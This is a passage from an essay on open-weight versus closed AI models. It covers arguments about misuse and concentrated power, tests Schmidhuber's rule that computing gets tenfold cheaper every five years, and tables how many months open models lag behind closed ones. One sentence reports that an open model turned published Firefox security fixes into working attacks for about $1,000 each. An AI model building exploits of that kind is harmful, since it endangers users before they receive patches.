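The comparison with Linux fails here. When somebody finds a hole in Linux, the maintainers publish a fix and users install it because the hole puts their own computers at risk. A misused model endangers other people, so a criminal whose copy will help with fraud has no reason to install a version that refuses. The large community that LAION's supporters relied on can find the problem and protect honest users, but it can't fix the copies criminals use, which matter most.

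A company can also keep its weights private and publish them later, once it knows more about the model, but it can't withdraw them if it discovers a danger after publishing. This is a strong reason for caution with the most capable models, but a weak one for the thousands of models that could do little harm no matter who used them.

The supporters gave a partial answer in the September letter, writing that keeping models closed is not "a lasting solution" because others quickly rebuild what one laboratory has made. If a rival will publish something similar within a year, secrecy delays access by at most a year. But that delay could be valuable if people use it to prepare, for example by fixing the software that the model could help criminals attack.

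### The danger of leaving AI to a few companies

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued against concentrated power in more detail than LAION did. Howard (2023) pointed out in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. To rule out misuse, regulators would have to keep the public away from the model itself and let people use only a restricted service. The company's own staff would still have the full model, and if AI became extremely powerful, this would give them an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to supervise them.

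Howard also doubted that the restrictions would work. Weights are only numbers and are easy to copy, so spies and criminals would try to get them through theft, bribery or blackmail. The public would then be the only group without access. He feared a lasting monopoly and warned that the effects of such rules might be "impossible to undo". Critics of open models likewise fear that a dangerous release could not be reversed.

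His warning is reasonable, because a company that ran the best model could influence what millions of people read and believe. Some of his other claims go too far. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, since models do harm only when somebody uses them. But developers use a model when they test it, sometimes giving it access to other computers, so it could do damage before any customer has seen it.

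Schmidhuber also thought that governments could not limit computing power, because people around the world could connect their machines over the internet and train a large model together. LAION's scientific director, Jenia Jitsev, told Hahn that a model the size of GPT-4 had to be trained on one machine in one place, because slow connections between sites would make training take many times longer. If Jitsev was right, the owners of the biggest machines can still train the next model first and run more copies of it than anyone else, even if weights are shared. Sharing weights therefore would not end the concentration of control, which is a good argument for LAION's proposal to build public supercomputers.

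Even if concentrated power is as dangerous as Howard thought, there are remedies besides publishing everything. Governments could send inspectors into the companies, require them to give independent researchers full access, or pay for a public laboratory that doesn't release its most dangerous models. The April letter's supporters were open to something like this when they asked for development "under controlled conditions with public oversight".

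The argument has since become more international. In June 2026, LeCun gave the keynote speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week in New York. In *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, an article about the speech, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) wrote that proprietary AI is too expensive and too centralised for most countries and companies to rely on. A month earlier, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had complained about China's enthusiasm for open models because they leave the technology largely outside the control of the United States or anyone else (IT之家, *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源*, 2026).

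Schmidt was complaining both that nobody controls a dangerous model and that the United States does not control it. The lack of any control should worry people everywhere, but for many other countries the lack of American control is the model's main attraction. LAION's supporters had warned in 2023 that Europe would come to depend on a few foreign companies. A European ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever the Chinese or American government decides, though it still depends on somebody else to train the next one.

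Schmidhuber expects the concentration of AI in a few companies to be temporary. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he predicted that AI "will not be controlled by a few big AI utilities", because small, cheap computers running open-source software will soon do what large data centres do today.

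## The prediction that cheap computing will let open models catch up, 2024 to 2026

Schmidhuber bases this forecast on his rule that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. In July 2024 田 asked whether he disliked the "scaling law", AI companies' expectation that bigger models trained with more computing power will perform better. He answered that he was the biggest fan of "the old scaling law", meaning his own rule about prices. He said that AI gets a hundred times cheaper every decade, so everybody will profit and not just a few big companies.

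He applied the rule to data centres in an interview, which a member of the search engine Mojeek's forum quoted in May 2025 under the title *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*. He predicted that a data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten, and that by then everyone will own "cheap but powerful and transparent AI".

In July 2026, he used the same arithmetic on the Big Technology Podcast to warn investors. He said that if companies spend $1,000 billion on AI chips now, "somebody is going to lose $900 billion" within five years, according to StationLM's transcript. He repeated the rule in October at a Tokyo symposium held by the company he had just begun to advise. He added that computers are ten million times cheaper than in 1991, Sakana AI reported.

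### Testing the tenfold rule

If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, the same money buys about 1.58 times as much computing each year as the year before, because 1.58^5 is roughly 10. By this rule, the price falls tenfold seven times over the 35 years from 1991 to 2026, which gives 10^7, the ten million he cited in Tokyo.

His other figures mostly agree with the rule. On the podcast he said that Konrad Zuse's computer of 1941 managed perhaps one operation per second, and that the same money now buys almost a billion billion. The rule gives 10^17, a tenth of a billion billion. But in his September note on self-improving AI, he wrote that computing was 100,000 times more expensive at the time of his experiments in the mid-1990s, whereas the rule gives more than a million. He may have copied the number from an older text.

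These checks show that he applies the rule fairly consistently, not that it is true. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has independent data on what buyers pay for AI chips. In that data, performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Schmidhuber's 58% is inside that range. At 49% a year, computing gets about seven times cheaper in five years, rather than ten times.

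A comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. Nvidia's GB300 chip, on sale since 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, while the rule predicts about 63 times. So the rule overestimates the improvement in recent AI chips a little, but it is a decent guide.

The rule applies only to computing, however. Schmidhuber told the podcast's host that robots are perhaps three times better than they were 25 years ago, because artificial hands and bodies improve far more slowly than chips. He still expects poor people to own "physical AIs" one day, but the rule doesn't support that prediction.

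### Who would lose $900 billion?

A chip can lose nine tenths of its price and still make its owner money. Suppose a company pays $100 for chips and earns $30 a year from them after running costs. After five years it has earned $150 and owns chips worth $10, so it has gained $60.

Schmidhuber therefore needs a second claim, that nobody has a business model to earn the money back. He argues that no AI company has a "moat", a lasting advantage over rivals, because whenever one sets a record, an open-source equivalent appears a few months later and keeps prices down. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has a similar worry about time. He said in heise online's *IBM CEO Considers Current AI Frenzy Unsustainable* that owners must get full use out of the hardware within five years, because "then you have to throw it away and refill it."

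"Nobody" is too strong, because at least one large user of these chips takes in more than it spends on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's annual rate of revenue above $65 billion. But Anthropic has other costs, its computing bill grows about fourfold a year, and its revenue does not guarantee that every data centre owner will be paid enough.

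The forecast about the $500 billion data centre has another problem, because a data centre includes buildings, cooling and power equipment as well as chips. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a large one, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If 60% of the $500 billion fell tenfold and the rest kept its value, the data centre would be worth $230 billion after five years, which is still a huge fall but far from the forecast $50 billion. His podcast version avoids this problem by counting only chips.

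Even if he is right about the losses, they would not by themselves put AI in the hands of ordinary people. The chips would still work after a crash, and probably only other very large companies could afford a bankrupt company's data centre.

### Models get cheaper faster than chips do

Schmidhuber's rule understates how quickly AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could correctly answer 75% of the questions on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

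*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cited earlier work that found about 25-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only threefold on another. But even a fivefold fall is much faster than chips alone can explain. If chips account for 1.5 of Epoch AI's 13-fold fall, the other factor of nearly nine must come from elsewhere, mainly better software and smaller models that do the work of larger ones.

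Schmidhuber allowed for this when he mentioned "increasingly efficient open-source AI software" in his data-centre forecast. In Tokyo he gave an example of how much computing better software could save. Today's usual transformers need a million times as much computing for a text a thousand times longer, while the "linear" kind, which he traces to his own work in 1991, needs only a thousand times as much.

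Training gets cheaper too. In its work on a combined score for many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the computing needed to train a model of the same ability falls about sixfold each year. Together with cheaper chips, this makes training such a model about nine times cheaper each year.

If these trends cut costs by the same factor each year, the number of years they take to close a hundredfold cost gap is log 100 divided by the log of that factor.

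| What gets cheaper | Fall in cost per year | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, by Schmidhuber's rule | 1.58-fold | 10 years |
| AI chips since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 11.5 years |
| Training a model of fixed ability | about 9-fold | 2.1 years |
| Running a model of fixed ability, low estimate | 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| Running a model of fixed ability, Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 1.8 years |

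So if running a model costs a hundred times too much for a small company today, the company may be able to afford something equally good in two or three years. This is much better for Schmidhuber's "little guy" than his own rule implies. It is less clearly good for open models, because o3 and Luna are both closed. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from the same data in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, arguing that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level.

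### Today's frontier is a moving target

Reaching today's frontier takes two or three years, but the leading companies will have advanced further by then. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 3,125 in five years. Under Schmidhuber's rule, a university with a fixed budget can buy only ten times as much computing after five years. If it can afford a hundredth of a frontier training run now, it will be able to afford only about one thirty-thousandth in five years.

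Frontier training costs cannot keep rising 3.5-fold a year indefinitely. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $500 billion in five years. Schmidhuber could reasonably answer that investors will give up before then and the rest of the world will catch up.

Cheaper computing would not close the gap, because the leaders can buy the cheaper chips too. Suppose a rival always has a hundredth of the leader's budget, and the cost of training a model of a given ability falls ninefold a year. The rival would stay 2.1 years behind the leader. To catch up, it would need a larger share of the money or better ideas than the leader has.

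Open models are much less than two years behind, so their makers must be doing more than waiting for cheaper chips. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. GPT-5 was less than six months old. Moonshot used about a tenth as much computing for training, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Training Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

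Followers can copy published methods and avoid repeating the leaders' failed experiments. They can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Schmidhuber says he introduced a form of it in 1991. Distillation makes catching up cheaper, but it requires a better model built by somebody else.

### How far behind open models are

People who say that open models are catching up may mean that these models now match what closed ones could do some time ago, that the delay is getting shorter, or that the best open model is as good as the best closed one on the same day. Schmidhuber means the first when he says that open source follows "a few months later", and he is roughly right.

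Epoch AI has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones several times. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the two on 17 benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied the lag in hacking ability, and The Decoder reported the results in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

| Published | What was compared | Delay of open models |
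|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability, Epoch AI | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability, Epoch AI | 4 months |
| 2026 | Public benchmarks, LessWrong post | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | Private benchmarks, LessWrong post | 8–10 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking ability, AISI | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking ability, Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

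The four-month figure favors open models. For each day of its study, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better, so an open model that was probably a little worse could count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the delay grew to six months.

The longer delays on private benchmarks also matter, because developers can tune a model to do well on public questions but not on secret ones. The private results are the better guide for Schmidhuber's purposes, since a user's own problems are not on a public test either.

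There is less evidence that the delay is getting shorter. In Epoch AI's general measurements it rose from three months to four, and in the LessWrong comparison it was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. AISI did find that the delay in hacking ability had shrunk, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

That improvement also leaves defenders less time to prepare, as AISI warned. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

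Open models have not caught up with closed ones. In the first five months of 2026, the best open models trailed by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index. The frontier rises by 14 points a year on that index, so the gap is about seven months of progress. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But on a different index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

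The newest releases are consistent with this. In late October the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Europe now has a very large open model, though we can't judge its quality from size alone. On 1 December Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo. It passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Moonshot's newer open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

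Ergo fails more than twice as often as Opus but costs a tenth as much. If Opus cost $10 a task (an invented price), Ergo would cost $1. A company that could tell which tasks had failed could try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. It would still be a customer of Anthropic, but it would spend an average of $4.50 per task, less than half the price of using Opus alone.

All these comparisons leave out models that nobody outside the companies can use. Epoch AI warns that the leading labs do not always release their best models, so the true delay is probably longer than the measured one. Its data include an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind, which has no score because the company had announced it but not released it.

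### Would catching up end the concentration?

Open models may not free AI from the control of a few large companies, because those companies make many of them. Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and now Amazon all offer open models, but they could keep their next ones closed. Meta gave away Llama but has offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only as a service. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max closed. Copies of older open models remain available but lose their value quickly.

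A gaming card that costs less than $2,500 could run models as capable as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier, according to an August 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, preserved on Longterm Wiki. This is the best evidence for Schmidhuber's prediction that AI will move from the cloud to small computers at home, although Epoch AI cautioned that small models may do worse in real use than on benchmarks. A programmer commenting on *How far behind are open models* sometimes preferred a small Qwen model to Claude Opus 4.6, which he could also use, because having to supervise the small model closely helped him understand his own code.

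Such a card can hold only about 40 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to the investor Tunguz, has 2.8 trillion, seventy times as many. A hospital could run K3 on a rack of servers, but a household could not.

Data-centre owners would also still be able to run more copies of a model. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents based on frontier models at once, or billions based on efficient open ones. If the price of computing falls tenfold, a person with $2,000 and a company with $20 billion can both buy ten times as much as before, but the company can still buy ten million times as much as the person.

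This inequality matters a great deal where people compete, as in hacking, financial trading or AI research. NNAISENSE's investing model, for example, is worth keeping secret only because it might be better than what other investors have. For many other purposes the inequality does not matter. Someone who wants a letter translated needs one good translation, and would gain little from a data centre that could produce a million more.

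In reply to Schmidhuber's forecast, a member of the Mojeek forum objected that people had once expected microcomputers to take power away from the owners of mainframes, the room-sized machines of large organisations. Everyone did get a computer, the member wrote, but corporations regained power with the "very mainframe-like" cloud. Hardware had become cheap enough for people to keep their documents and photographs at home, but many let a few companies store them because it was easier and they could reach their files from anywhere.

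Schmidhuber's favourite comparison has the same weakness. On the podcast he recalled a rich man in the 1980s with a telephone in his Porsche, and pointed out that people in developing countries now own far more powerful phones. But nearly all of those phones run software controlled by Apple or Google. He also told 田 about taxi drivers in China who once needed a picture of his hotel and now use their phones to translate. He said the translation used research from his laboratory, but that "resourceful and powerful companies" had turned it into a service. Those companies controlled the service even though the method was open and the phones were cheap.

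He does not seem to have answered the cloud objection directly. Judging by his argument about costs, he would probably say that cloud companies can stay large without controlling AI. He already compares them to electricity companies, which have to borrow heavily to build equipment. If customers can download a model nearly as good as the one they rent, the owner of the rented model cannot charge much more than the cost of running it or force them to stay.

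This would be a good answer on price, and the rapid fall in the cost of AI supports it. It is weaker on control, because customers stay with a company for reasons besides price. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* suggested that companies that could not rely on a fixed level of ability would have to keep improving their models or compete on other services, such as better integration with customers' software. A business that has connected a company's AI to its email, accounts and customer records cannot replace it just by downloading another model.
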